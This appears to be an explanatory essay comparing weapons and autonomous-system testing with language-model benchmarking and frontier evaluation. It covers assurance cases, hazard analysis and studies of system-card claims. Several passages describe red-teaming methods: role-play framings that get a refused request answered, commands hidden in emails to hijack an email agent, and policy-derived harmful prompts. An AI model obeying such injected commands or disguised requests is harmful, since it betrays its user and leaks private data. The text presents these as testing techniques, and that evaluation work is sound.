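# How language-model evaluation compares with the older testing of autonomous systems

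## Who are the two communities, and where did each get its way of testing?

Test and evaluation, or T&E, is the engineering practice of running planned tests on a system to judge whether it is fit for its intended use. Armed forces rely on it before they buy a weapon. Since at least the early 1990s, American defense agencies and robot builders have also applied it to autonomous systems, meaning driverless ground vehicles, undersea craft and other machines that carry out a task with nobody at the controls. Frontier-model evaluation is the testing of the most capable general-purpose AI models, today mainly large language models. Its practitioners look for abilities, dangerous capabilities such as helping someone break into a computer network, and unwanted behavior such as lying to the user.

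Military testers of autonomous systems and evaluators of frontier language models both test machines whose responses nobody can list in advance, but they answer to different people. Military testers work for a buyer who wants to know whether a product will do its job in the field. Frontier evaluation grew out of machine-learning benchmarks, which researchers and their funders use to find out whose method works best. The two histories overlap, because the US Department of Defense paid for a good part of both.

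### Testing before a purchase

An American weapon goes through two main kinds of test before it reaches the troops. Developmental testing happens during design, when engineers look for faults and check the system against its specification. Operational testing comes later, when the design is more or less finished and typical users try the system under realistic conditions to see whether it does its job. *An Introduction to Operational Testing and AFOTEC Mission, History, and Policy* (Benson, 1991), written for the Air Force's operational test center, describes how ordinary crews and maintainers take over from test pilots and the contractor's technicians.

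The Javelin, a portable antitank missile, shows why operational testing exists. *Test and Evaluation* (1997), a review by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, describes the case. The Army had made more than 50 design changes since the missile's first operational test in 1993, and it argued that good results in technical tests were enough assurance. The Pentagon's operational test office disagreed and got another round, in which soldiers had to carry the missiles a representative distance before firing them. Missiles they had carried then failed to leave the launch tube because of a badly designed wiring harness on an external restraining pin, and the Army redesigned the harness. Engineers are unlikely to find such a fault if they move the missile straight from its crate to a test stand.

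*Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies committee study for the Air Force, describes the traditional testing of aircraft as two phases that do not overlap. A system that fails developmental testing goes back to its designers, and one that passes moves on to operational testing. If it fails there, it returns to the developmental stage; if it passes, the Air Force clears it for the field. In practice the phases were less separate, at least by 1991, when Benson wrote that the first operational tests normally overlapped with developmental ones and shared many of their resources, with a dedicated operational phase only at the end.

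Engineers also distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification meets the real need. Suppose a hospital orders a delivery robot that must stop within two meters of noticing an obstacle. A robot that stops in 1.8 meters passes verification. But if the hospital's corridors have blind corners where a patient can step out one meter ahead of the robot, the specification was wrong and the robot fails validation.

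### How Congress came to create DOT&E

American weapons testing began before 1983, the year accounts of it usually start from. The Air Force had a proving ground for it in 1941 and an independent operational test center from 1974. By fiscal 1983, every military service had a test agency separate from both the commands that developed the equipment and those that used it, according to the Department of Defense's report on that year's testing.

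In the early 1980s, critics complained that these arrangements had too little force. During the debate over the new law, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected in *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons* that testers often used easy targets in unthreatening surroundings. It also said that when a weapon did badly, officials often lowered the standard until it passed, and that the Pentagon official responsible for operational testing had little real authority. In 1983, Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) to oversee operational testing and report to Congress on it. According to the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?*, Pentagon leaders and the defense industry vehemently objected. David Pryor, one of the senators behind the law, defended it in a 1995 floor speech, *Operational Test and Evaluation*, warning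 that without an independent office the Pentagon would go back to "students grading their own exams".

Accounts of the failures that led to the law usually cite two weapons. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, a 2025 analysis by the advocacy group Project On Government Oversight, names the M16 rifle, which jammed in combat, and the Sergeant York, an Army antiaircraft gun. It quotes a Marine who reported that as many as half the rifles failed in a fight.

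The Sergeant York gun was partly a reason for creating the office and partly its first famous case. Its troubles were on record before 1983. In 1984, GAO told Congress that a check test begun in November 1981 had shown that the contractor had not fixed faults already known when the Army chose the design. The tests that led to the gun's cancellation came after the law. Time reported in 1985 that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had ordered a $54 million series of trials under battlefield conditions, which the new office monitored. Its director, Jack Krings, concluded that the gun was "not operationally effective" in its protective role. By then the Pentagon had paid $1.8 billion for 65 of the guns, and Weinberger canceled the program that August.

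The law also had causes beyond the two bad weapons. A 1985 GAO review found too little operational testing before production in every major program it examined, including the F/A-18 fighter and the B-1B bomber. Later operational tests of the F/A-18 uncovered problems that required expensive repairs to aircraft already built. In 1997, GAO attributed the founding of DOT&E to conflicts of interest: the people responsible for acquiring weapons also oversaw the operational tests, and systems that performed poorly reached the troops. That explanation fits the evidence better than the story of the rifle and the gun. It also explains why Congress changed who oversaw the tests but left the test methods largely alone.

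### From weapons to machines that act alone

The Pentagon extended this existing testing apparatus to unmanned systems. Its Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires the usual sequence of verification, validation, and realistic developmental and operational tests. Senior officials must also approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding.

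The most recent document in this line is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025). It offers non-binding advice, mainly to the independent government teams that plan and run developmental tests on military systems. The guidebook starts from the absence of a human operator. A pilot or driver observes, assesses the situation, decides and acts many times a minute, and an autonomous vehicle has to do this itself in whatever conditions it meets. This creates several difficulties. Program offices write requirements for the machine's behavior that are too broad, too narrow or impossible to test. When nobody can inspect how a component works, performance is unknown in any conditions that testers have not tried. Responsibility for safety moves from the user toward the designer, the developer and the tester.

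The guidebook distinguishes autonomy, which means that people have delegated a task to a machine, from AI, which is one means of getting the task done. Each calls for its own kind of measurement. A tester can measure the performance of an image-recognition component, such as the share of trucks it labels correctly, before anyone has decided where to install it. Once the component is in a vehicle, the tester needs measures of effectiveness, such as whether the supply convoy arrives. Because the guidebook is concerned with whole machines, it covers military systems that act physically in the world and excludes business software, decision aids that do not physically act, and commercial products not intended for military use. An ordinary chatbot is excluded on more than one of these grounds, though the Pentagon has a companion guidebook for AI-enabled systems.

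The community that tests autonomous systems had not worked out how to test systems that learn from data, so AI companies had no finished method to look up. The Department of Defense calls the challenges of testing autonomy novel and expects parts of its advice to go out of date. The National Academies committee found that, in 2023, the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI, and that procedures which had worked well for most of its weapons for 70 years fail when testers apply them to AI and software. One speaker told the committee, "We are not classically trained to do this [type of] T&E."

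### Testing to rank methods

The other line of testing uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. Benchmarks also began with purchasing. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces them to a commercial report service that, from 1962, measured computers from different vendors on the same prototype tasks. By 1976 the US government was running standard sets of mock programs before it bought computers. According to the history in *More than Marketing?* (2024), public buyers had a duty to compare vendors fairly and thoroughly, while a private firm could settle for a cheaper comparison.

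AI adopted benchmarks for a different reason. After disappointments and deep funding cuts, managers at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, at times just ARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, needed a way to tell whether researchers were making progress. DARPA had been one of AI's main backers since the field's early days, and researchers had promised it a great deal. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, recall a 1966 project in which students were to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. The engineer John Pierce had complained of a field deceived by glamour. Senior language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) described years of "patient money" from DARPA with no deliverables attached, when researchers showed progress by giving demonstrations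 that made colleagues gasp.

The language-model community got its way of testing from the Common Task Framework, which took shape in the 1980s in research on speech recognition and machine translation. Raji and colleagues name Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA as its main promoters. Every competitor gets the same task, such as transcribing speech, and the same public training data, such as recordings with correct transcripts. A referee then scores all the programs by one agreed measure, such as the share of words they get wrong, on recordings that the builders have not used. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, supplied test material for DARPA's speech tests, with rounds in March and October 1987, June 1988 and February 1989. Between rounds, researchers could score their own programs, so instead of seeing results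 about twice a year, they could run an experiment every hour and keep whatever helped.

The held-out test set is what makes the score worth having, and the arithmetic is simple. For a model *f* and a test set of *n* examples, each with an input *x* and a correct answer *y*, the score is the average error:

R̂(*f*) = (1/*n*) · Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

Here ℓ measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one; in the simplest case it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together let a researcher treat the formula's result as an estimate of the model's average error on new examples of the same kind: the test data must be independent of the model, so nobody may train on them; the examples must be independent draws from a single source; and there must be enough of them. Weaker versions of these conditions are sometimes sufficient.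 The formula has no term for a user or a mission, so it doesn't account for a soldier first carrying the missile through a field unless the data include that.

DARPA had the money and authority to make this the normal way to work in the research it funded. Like the Army, it was deciding what to spend money on, but it was choosing among research groups and approaches. The developers of a method that ranked first got another grant, and other researchers copied the method. No one took a good score in 1988 as evidence that a program was ready for use in air traffic control. The change also took time to spread. The researchers whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed mostly placed the rise of benchmarks across language research in the late 1990s and early 2000s. One of them remembered DARPA demanding metrics every year under Anthony Tether, who became its director in 2001.

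Machine learning adopted the practice of testing on shared datasets from the late 1980s, when the graduate student David Aha put a collection of datasets online at the University of California, Irvine. Researchers were already splitting data into a training part and a testing part, but the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) credits the field's transformation to everybody reusing the same datasets as benchmarks. The most famous successor to Aha's collection was ImageNet, a set of labeled photographs with about 20 times as many categories as earlier popular image benchmarks. At a conference in December 2012, researchers presented AlexNet, a neural network with a breakthrough error rate on ImageNet. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats that result as the accepted starting point of the shift to deep learning. Language researchers built their own collections,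 including GLUE and SuperGLUE, which each combine several tests of language understanding.

By then researchers were using the framework for more than its makers had designed it to do. Raji and colleagues point out that the original tasks were narrow and practical, so anyone could ask whether the test resembled the job. A benchmark for "general" language understanding has no specific job to compare it with, and they argue that its builders tend to use whatever tasks are available.

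Large language models made the difficulty urgent in the 2020s because developers now released the same model to the public as a product. These developers added other kinds of tests. Red-teaming is a deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs that make a system fail or misbehave. For example, a tester who has seen a chatbot refuse to explain how to make a poison might ask again while posing as a novelist. The name comes from military exercises, in which a red team plays the enemy. A dangerous-capability evaluation gives the model a task that stands in for a feared use, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and measures how far it gets. At release, the developer publishes a system card, which reports the model's test results and expected behavior. The card may include a programming benchmark score and the share of harmful requests that the model refused.

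Developers now use these results to decide whether to release a model, add safeguards or hold it back. That decision is much closer to the Army's question about the Javelin than to DARPA's question about speech programs, but frontier evaluators took their tools from a tradition of ranking systems.

### Robots in the field

A third, smaller line of work lies between the other two. People from both met in September 1992 at a two-day NIST workshop in Gaithersburg, Maryland, on how to measure the semi-autonomous ground vehicles that ARPA was then paying to develop for the Army. The participants included computer-vision researchers from universities and companies, as well as staff of the Army's testing and analysis organizations. They split into four groups, on sensing, planning, target-finding and the complete vehicle, and their reports appear in Herman (1993), *Report of the ARPA/NIST Workshop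 on Performance Evaluation of Unmanned Ground Vehicle Technologies*.

They agreed that two kinds of people want test results. Customers, from the Army's general staff to Congress, care about overall performance on their own tasks and hardly at all about the technology inside. Developers want to know which part is weak and whether the latest change helped. For example, a tester can treat a road-following vehicle as a closed box and grade how smoothly it steers, or measure separately how accurately the vision program finds the middle of the road and how well the steering keeps to that line. The sensing group preferred the second way for its own work, because a tester can't tell from a smooth ride which component was responsible, but accepted that the first would sometimes be necessary. Testers could compare the results with the true layout of the terrain, a human doing the same job, or an earlier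 version of the machine.

The roboticists who organized the workshop were also open about a financial motive for measuring performance. Military planners could not include unmanned vehicles in requirements and purchase plans until they knew what the vehicles could do. Without such plans, according to the report, research budgets would stay small and unpredictable. Later field programs also involved both researchers and government. In DARPA's PerceptOR tests, government teams sent robots built by research groups across unfamiliar ground.

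The table sets the two larger practices side by side.

| | Acquisition testing of weapons and autonomous systems | Benchmarking and frontier-model evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | To judge whether a product is fit for its intended use | To rank methods and models; in the 2020s, also to judge whether a model is safe enough to release |
| **Object tested** | A whole system with its users, on a mission | A trained model, often with no single use in view |
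| **Source of tests** | The specification and the conditions of the expected mission | Shared datasets, tasks that researchers devise, red-teamers' attacks |
| **Tester** | Contractor and government engineers, then a service test agency, with DOT&E overseeing major programs | Researchers, the developer's own staff, outside evaluators |
| **Consequence** | Redesign, further tests, or a decision on full-rate production | Publication and funding; for frontier models, release, added safeguards or delay |

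## What is each test supposed to establish?

A buyer can learn little from a score of 96 percent until somebody has stated what the system must do and what harm its failure could cause. Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants try to specify both before they test. Language-model evaluators more often start with an existing benchmark and work out afterward what its scores mean.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), by two specialists in software for critical systems, divides the older process into eight steps, which an aircraft's autopilot can illustrate.

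### From the environment to the assurance case

1. Engineers describe the environment: the airplane, the weather, the sensors and the ways they fail, and the people and other systems that the autopilot deals with.
2. They write system requirements, which state the effect the autopilot must have on that environment, such as holding altitude within a certain range. How it does so remains open.
3. They carry out a hazard analysis, looking for circumstances that could lead to harm, such as the nose pitching down when nobody has commanded it.
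4. They write safety requirements to deal with the hazards. One might be that no single fault may cause a catastrophe, and another might limit how often a failure may occur.
5. They validate the requirements by checking that these eliminate or reduce every hazard. A remedy can bring new hazards, since a fire-suppression system can itself fail, so engineers repeat the analysis until it settles.
6. They write a specification of how the system will work.
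7. They verify that the specification and the finished system satisfy the safety requirements.
8. They assemble an assurance case, a structured argument that all this work justifies putting the system into service.

Most testing belongs to verification. Yet Bloomfield and Rushby maintain that no modern aircraft has had an accident because verification failed. They attribute all modern aircraft failures to faults in requirements validation, sometimes together with faults in the steps before it or wider organizational failings. Aviation verifies its software with fairly elementary methods, mainly code review, automated analysis and testing. These are slow and expensive, but the industry knows how to do them.

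Bloomfield and Rushby's example is the fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. The airplane had flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, nobody had dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single such sensor. Software can meet its specification in every test and still be dangerous if no requirement covers what happens when the sensor is wrong.

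The claim is sweeping, and MCAS is the only accident they cite for it. It also describes an industry that is already good at verification, so it doesn't show that verification matters less elsewhere. Bloomfield and Rushby expect two problems with language models. Nobody understands a trained model well enough to specify how it works and check it against that specification. And because other companies build a general-purpose model into many different products, its developer often doesn't know the environment it will be used in.

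### Following a hazard to its evidence

Engineers connect these steps through traceability, a recorded link from each hazard or requirement to the tests that address it and the results of those tests. Suppose a company is building an email agent, a language model that uses software tools to read an employee's inbox, write and send replies, and clear out old messages. Its record might look like this, with invented figures.

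| Hazard | Requirement | Test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends private information to the wrong person | The agent must leave out anything the recipient is not entitled to see, unless the user approves it | 200 requests for replies, with a salary or a medical appointment somewhere in the inbox | Version 1.3, March 4: 3 leaks in 200 replies; fault still open |
| The agent obeys a command that a stranger has hidden in an email | The agent must take instructions only from its user | 100 incoming emails with hidden commands | Version 1.3, March 6: the agent ignored all 100 |
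| The agent deletes messages that the user still needs | The agent must not delete a message permanently until the user confirms | | |

A manager who reads the table from left to right finds that nobody has tested deletion. Reading from right to left also reveals any tests that don't address a hazard. Suppose the agent also scores 96 percent on a benchmark of business English. Customers may care about good English, but the score is unrelated to any of the three hazards, so it can't fill the empty cells.

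The evidence column gives a version number because a result for one version may not hold for the next. *Silent Updates* (2026) describes a case where the version is missing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports detailed safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are names for families of models. OpenAI's programming interface offers dated versions, such as the one from August 7, 2025, but the card does not specify which of them the scores are for, so an outside auditor cannot tie the results to the product.

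### From the evidence up to a claim

An assurance case follows the same links in the opposite direction, from test results up to a claim about the system. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes assurance cases for the Pentagon's AI. The top-level claim in each case is that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks.

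For the email agent, the top claim might be that office staff can safely let it handle their mail. Below it are three smaller claims, one for each hazard, and below those are the test results. The top claim follows only if all three smaller claims hold and the company has missed no other serious hazard. That last condition is easy to forget because a missing hazard has no row in the table. Without evidence on deletion, the argument fails however well the agent does on everything else.

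Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, also separate what testers measured from what they want to know. The team measured that the agent ignored 100 hidden commands, but the company wants to know whether it will ignore the commands that strangers really send. That inference needs a justification, and engineers have an established theory that provides one for some kinds of software testing. Bloomfield and Rushby find no such theories in AI evaluation, and they think random testing and red-teaming can give very little confidence. They also ask how far a result favors the claim over its opposite. If the 100 commands were so clumsy that any model would ignore them, a perfect score would be almost no evidence for the claim.

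A "defeater" is a recorded doubt about some part of the argument. For example, a reviewer might question the second row of the table because all 100 hidden commands were in English. Before the case is finished, either the team must answer the doubt, perhaps by testing other languages, or the company must accept it as a remaining risk. Answered defeaters stay on file so that a later evaluator with the same worry can find the answer. Recording defeaters is meant to counter complacency and confirmation bias, which Bloomfield and Rushby regard as the primary hazards of assurance work. The Department of Defense also recommends the practice for autonomous systems, but warns that assurance cases take a great deal of time and that overall confidence in one is hard to calculate.

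### Thresholds, policies and system cards

Frontier developers publish documents that could partly serve as requirements. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, notes that all the frontier companies have safety frameworks that define capability thresholds and the precautions that go with them. These commitments are conditional. For example, a company might promise that if a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, it will not release the model without stronger filters.

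An evaluation tied to such a threshold has a clearer purpose than most benchmarks, because its result determines whether the "if" part is true. But the promise commits the company to act and does not state how the model must behave. Testing the model's knowledge of viruses also does not show whether the filters work. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) expresses the relation between safeguards and abilities as safety constraints. Safeguards must always match or exceed the abilities of the deployed model. If they fall behind, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. Checking these constraints requires testing the safeguards and testing whether anybody would notice a mismatch.

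It is less clear how developers choose the hazards behind their thresholds. Mylius found that the frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but describe no systematic method. Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar complaint about the commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. These concentrate on catastrophic misuse, with no explanation of why those applications and hazards were chosen.

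Some developers publish documents that come closer to describing behavior, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which state how their models should act. But a principle such as honesty needs conditions and a pass mark before a tester can use it. Usage policies are more concrete, but they list what customers may not do, so a tester has to convert each ban into a requirement for the model. For example, if customers may not use the model to plan an attack, the model must refuse to help plan one.

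Aircraft engineers write requirements before there is anything to test, whereas system cards mostly report how a finished model behaved. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) quotes a documented claim that models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts", a candid report that nobody would have written as a requirement. The paper also describes an earlier analysis in which Khuu and colleagues traced 74 claims in the GPT-5 system card back to 22 requirements that the card only implied, and found gaps in the supporting evidence.

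### How many published claims can an outsider test?

Moshood and colleagues, at Oregon State University, then tested models against their own documentation, using a procedure they call LEST. They searched the system cards of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for statements about self-harm, violent content and bias. A program extracted 178 candidate sentences. Three researchers read each one and kept 56 as safety claims.

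Only 29 of the 56 claims were testable by prompt, meaning a person could send the model a message and learn something relevant from its reply. Of the other 27 claims, 18 concerned internal behavior or an evaluation that outsiders cannot repeat, six concerned a single component in isolation, such as a filter, and three were claims that no prompt could settle objectively. In Anthropic's card, 20 of 31 claims were testable, compared with 9 of 25 in OpenAI's.

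The team then picked 97 harmful requests in the same subject areas from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark of 440 prompts that measures whether models refuse. For each of the 29 testable claims, the researchers checked whether any of the 97 prompts tested the behavior the claim described. At least one prompt did for 17 of the claims, but the other 12 had no relevant prompt, even though the benchmark covered their general subject.

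Refusal was the right measure for 11 of the 29 claims, and the prompts tested 9 of those. Claude refused 94 of the 97 requests and GPT-5.5 refused 93, so both models look dependable on the benchmark alone. The researchers also sent each model 1,836 variants of the requests. A program made the variants by swapping in near-synonyms, adding or removing a modifier, paraphrasing, changing "I" to "a person", or replacing one social group with another. A claim was in doubt if the model refused the original request but complied with a variant.

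Three AI judges, voting by majority, flagged 312 such changes, about sixteen times as many as the 19 that human reviewers confirmed. In 159 of the flagged cases, the variant no longer had the harmful intent of the original, and in many others the model had not really complied. Still, the 19 confirmed failures contradicted 6 of the 9 claims.

The figure of 17 out of 29 comes from only one selection from one public benchmark. Both developers also run their own tests, so the other 12 claims may well have evidence behind them. Still, an outsider who uses a well-known benchmark in the right subject area can miss about four in ten testable claims.

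Some of the links between claims and prompts are also debatable. Anthropic reported that on a benchmark of questions about social stereotypes, Claude abstained too often but "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". Moshood and colleagues counted this claim as contradicted because Claude answered one prompt variant with a list of slurs against Asian Americans. The answer was bad, but Anthropic could reply that its claim described results on the stereotype questions. The reviewers often disagreed about whether refusal was the right measure for a claim. Their agreement was 0.457, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

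The study covers two models and three subjects and tests only claims for which refusal is the right measure. People checked only the cases that the AI judges had flagged, so the count leaves out any failure the judges missed. The program that searched the system cards missed five of the 15 relevant sections, but the researchers saw no claim in those five that they could have tested by measuring refusals.

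### Tests written from the rules

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Shield*, avoid the problem of matching old prompts to new claims by generating the tests from the rules. Their system, published in May, starts from 16 usage policies of nine AI companies and the prohibitions in four Chinese regulatory documents. A language model splits the text into single bans, so that a ban on distributing drugs or firearms becomes two. It then translates each ban into a logical rule:

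∀*x*, *y*: *P*(*x*, *y*) ⇒ Violation(*Rᵢ*)

In words, rule *Rᵢ* is violated whenever *x* and *y* stand in the relation *P*. Here *x* might be a user, *y* a firearm, and *P* the act of distributing it. The system joins the actors, objects and actions from all the rules into one network and takes random walks through it, which yields combinations that no single rule mentions. Another language model turns each walk into a request with an innocent setting, such as a screenwriter's research, while keeping the request linked to the policy.

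Lu and colleagues generated 28,660 requests for about $70, with at least one request that would violate each rule. This is full coverage only in the weakest sense, since one request hardly tests a rule. Measuring coverage of the conditions in which a system operates is harder. They tried the method on six small open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and on most of them it produced far more violations than existing benchmarks did. On Mistral, one AI judge counted 13,722 violations, compared with 2,850 for the best competing benchmark.

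Lu and colleagues counted total failures but matched the number of requests only in the comparison with automated red-teaming, which gave their system an advantage over smaller fixed benchmarks. They also relied on AI judges, and the LEST result is a reason to treat such counts with caution. Their tests consist of single messages, so they can't detect a danger that builds up over a conversation or a long task.

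The logical rules seem to add only a little. When Lu and colleagues gave a language model the raw policies and asked it to write harmful requests, 88.9 percent of the requests tested the stated bans as intended, compared with 92.9 percent when they used the logical rules. Most of the gain apparently comes from starting with a policy at all. Tests derived from a policy can cover only the dangers its writers thought of.

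### Looking for hazards nobody has listed

Engineers of older autonomous systems use hazard analysis to find dangers missing from their list of known dangers, and the method was applied early to language models. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's program-writing model Codex, included a hazard analysis. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) then set out the method in full in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*.

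Khlaaf and colleagues graded each hazard by severity, from 1 for catastrophic to 4 for minor, and by probability, from A for frequent to E for improbable. Conventional severity categories did not fit a language model, so they added harms such as discrimination and radicalization. A sample table lists each hazard's source, trigger, effects and controls, along with a way to verify the controls. In one row, a programmer gives Codex code that contains a bug, and Codex continues it with more defects. They rated this hazard 2B, which their scheme classes as unacceptable. Controls such as security-checking tools lowered the rating to 2C, where senior management must decide whether to accept the risk. Red-teaming and human evaluation were meant to check that the controls worked, so the red-teamers had a stated hazard to work on and a decision that depended on the result.

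Engineers normally know roughly what a machine can do before they ask how it might cause harm. Nobody knew this about Codex, so Khlaaf and colleagues evaluated its abilities first. They estimated the probability of each harm in words because they seldom had data for numbers. Some ratings depended on what Codex could not yet do. For example, they rated its use to build weapons systems as improbable because it could handle only small, tightly specified tasks. A more capable model would need a new rating.

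More recent work has mostly used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts first identify the losses to avoid and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. Next they draw the system as a set of controllers, human or machine, with the commands they give and the feedback they receive. They then ask how each command could become unsafe and work out what might cause that. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) stresses that the resulting requirements are traceable, because each has a recorded link to a hazard and a loss.

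Consider the user's approval before the email agent deletes a message. STPA gives four ways for a command to go wrong:

- The user never gets the chance to refuse.
- The user approves out of habit and loses an important message.
- The approval arrives after the agent has already deleted the message.
- The approval lasts too long, because the agent treats one "yes" as permission for every later deletion.

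No component has broken in the second case, so an analyst who looked only for faulty parts could miss it. The case also suggests a test with tired, busy users, which the original table did not include.

The Department of Defense reports that a team applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the aircraft had gone through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear procedures for handing control between human and machine, and the findings led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. Testers of autonomous systems therefore had a good method available that their standard process had not included.

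The evidence for language models is thinner. In 2025, Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent used inside an AI company. The analysis identified technical, human and organizational causes of harm that the sketch had not made explicit. But the sketch was never meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius did not compare STPA with another systematic method, which might have found the same causes. Mylius also mentions that Ayvali applied STPA to the whole AI development process that year. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a language-model tool that performs hazard analysis. The hazards it identifies include unlogged calls to the model and results that come from different model versions without any indication, which would break a trace just as the GPT-5 system card does.

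Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, take the analysis as far as rules that a computer can enforce. In their example, an agent that resolves calendar conflicts moves a user's work meeting to make room for treatment for a sexually transmitted disease, then reveals the reason in an email to the user's colleagues. They ask who has a stake in the agent and what each person values, and they count a violation of any of those values as a loss. The user values privacy, so a leak is a loss. From this they derive a requirement that notices contain only essential details, and then a precise rule that no email may include data private to anyone but its recipient.

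A separate program would check each email against the rules before it was sent, so safety would not depend on the language model's judgment. Doshi and colleagues tested a mathematical model of this design. Their analysis quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them, though it searched only sequences of limited length. They had not yet built the checking program for real agents, and it would depend on private information being labelled correctly.

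### A model with no fixed use

Doshi and colleagues chose a calendar agent because they think precise safety requirements are difficult to state for a general-purpose one. Many people would go further and say that a model with no fixed use can have no requirements, since a chatbot has no purpose as specific as an autopilot's task of holding altitude. Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this. They point out that the US aviation regulator certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, and approves software only as part of a particular airplane. On that view, whoever builds a medical or legal product on a language model should do the hazard analysis.

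The objection is weaker than it seems, because some prohibitions hold in nearly every use, and developers already publish them in their usage policies. Uses differ mainly in how much an error matters. A wrong drug dose is harmless in a detective story but could kill someone if it appears in a hospital's records. Developers also sell their own finished products, such as coding agents, and they know a good deal about the users and tools involved.

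Bloomfield and Rushby propose analyzing representative uses of the general model. A developer would choose several realistic applications and apply the eight steps to each, especially hazard analysis and the validation of requirements. They want the developer to include everyday uses as well as the worst cases, because a small harm can become intolerable when it affects millions of people. The proposal gives testers something definite to test against, but a developer could pick easy uses, and customers will invent others. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask for an open assessment across a wide range of applications, but they don't explain who should conduct it or how many uses would be enough.

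The older field is also weaker than the objection assumes, because its requirements for autonomous behavior are often vague or untestable. The Department of Defense describes engineers trying to write a requirement that a robot arm avoid objects while it picks up a tool. They may write that the arm shall not touch objects and that it shall grasp the tool, which is a contradiction because the tool is an object. They may list the objects to avoid, but the list will omit any that are added to the bench later. Or they may remove the difficult behavior from the requirements as untestable, which leaves the designer to guess what the buyer wants.

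The robot arm has a specific bench, tool and owner, so its engineers can narrow the problem in a way that the developer of a general chatbot cannot. The department advises writing down which decisions are left to the machine, the minimum it must achieve and the conditions assumed in the requirements. A company with an email agent could do all of this before running any benchmarks.

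## How are the test situations chosen?

A requirement that a car not hit pedestrians does not specify where the pedestrian is, how fast the car is going or what blocks the view. Testers have to settle these details before they can run a test, and their choices largely determine which faults it can find. Engineers who test autonomous vehicles settle the details in stages, then pick situations by sampling or by search. Language-model evaluators make the same kind of choice when they decide what to type into a chatbot, but they often skip the intermediate stages.

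### From words to numbers

In driving, the staged approach goes back to a German research project called PEGASUS. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing* that validating a self-driving car on real roads would take billions of miles. Engineers therefore write scenarios for the situations that matter, each at up to four levels of detail, and run them in a simulator.

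A pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van can be described as a scenario at four levels. The functional scenario describes the event in ordinary words. The abstract scenario uses defined terms for the road, the van and the pedestrian, so that a computer can process it. The logical scenario adds parameters, each with a range of values. The concrete scenario gives each parameter a single value, so that anyone can repeat the test. The table shows the logical and concrete levels, with invented figures.

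| Parameter | Logical scenario | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 30 to 50 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Speed of the pedestrian | 0.5 to 3 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Distance between them when the pedestrian appears | 5 to 40 m | 18 m |

A colleague who reads the logical scenario can object that a running child may be faster than 3 m/s. If the tests were only listed separately, the colleague would first have to work out what they had in common. The ranges also show how much there is to test. Ten values for each of the three parameters give 1,000 concrete scenarios, and three more parameters, such as rain, daylight and street width, make it a million.

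Testers of autonomous ships work in the same way. *Assessing Scene Generation Techniques for Testing COLREGS-Compliance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (Frey, 2025) starts with encounters described in general terms, turns them into geometric constraints, and then searches for exact ship positions. Within a few minutes, the method produces varied, high-risk encounters of up to six vessels.

### Drawing situations at random

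*A Survey of Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Wang, Ma and Lai, 2024) divides scenario generation methods into non-adaptive and adaptive ones. An adaptive method uses the results so far to choose the next situation. Domain randomization and sampling from recorded operations are non-adaptive in their basic forms.

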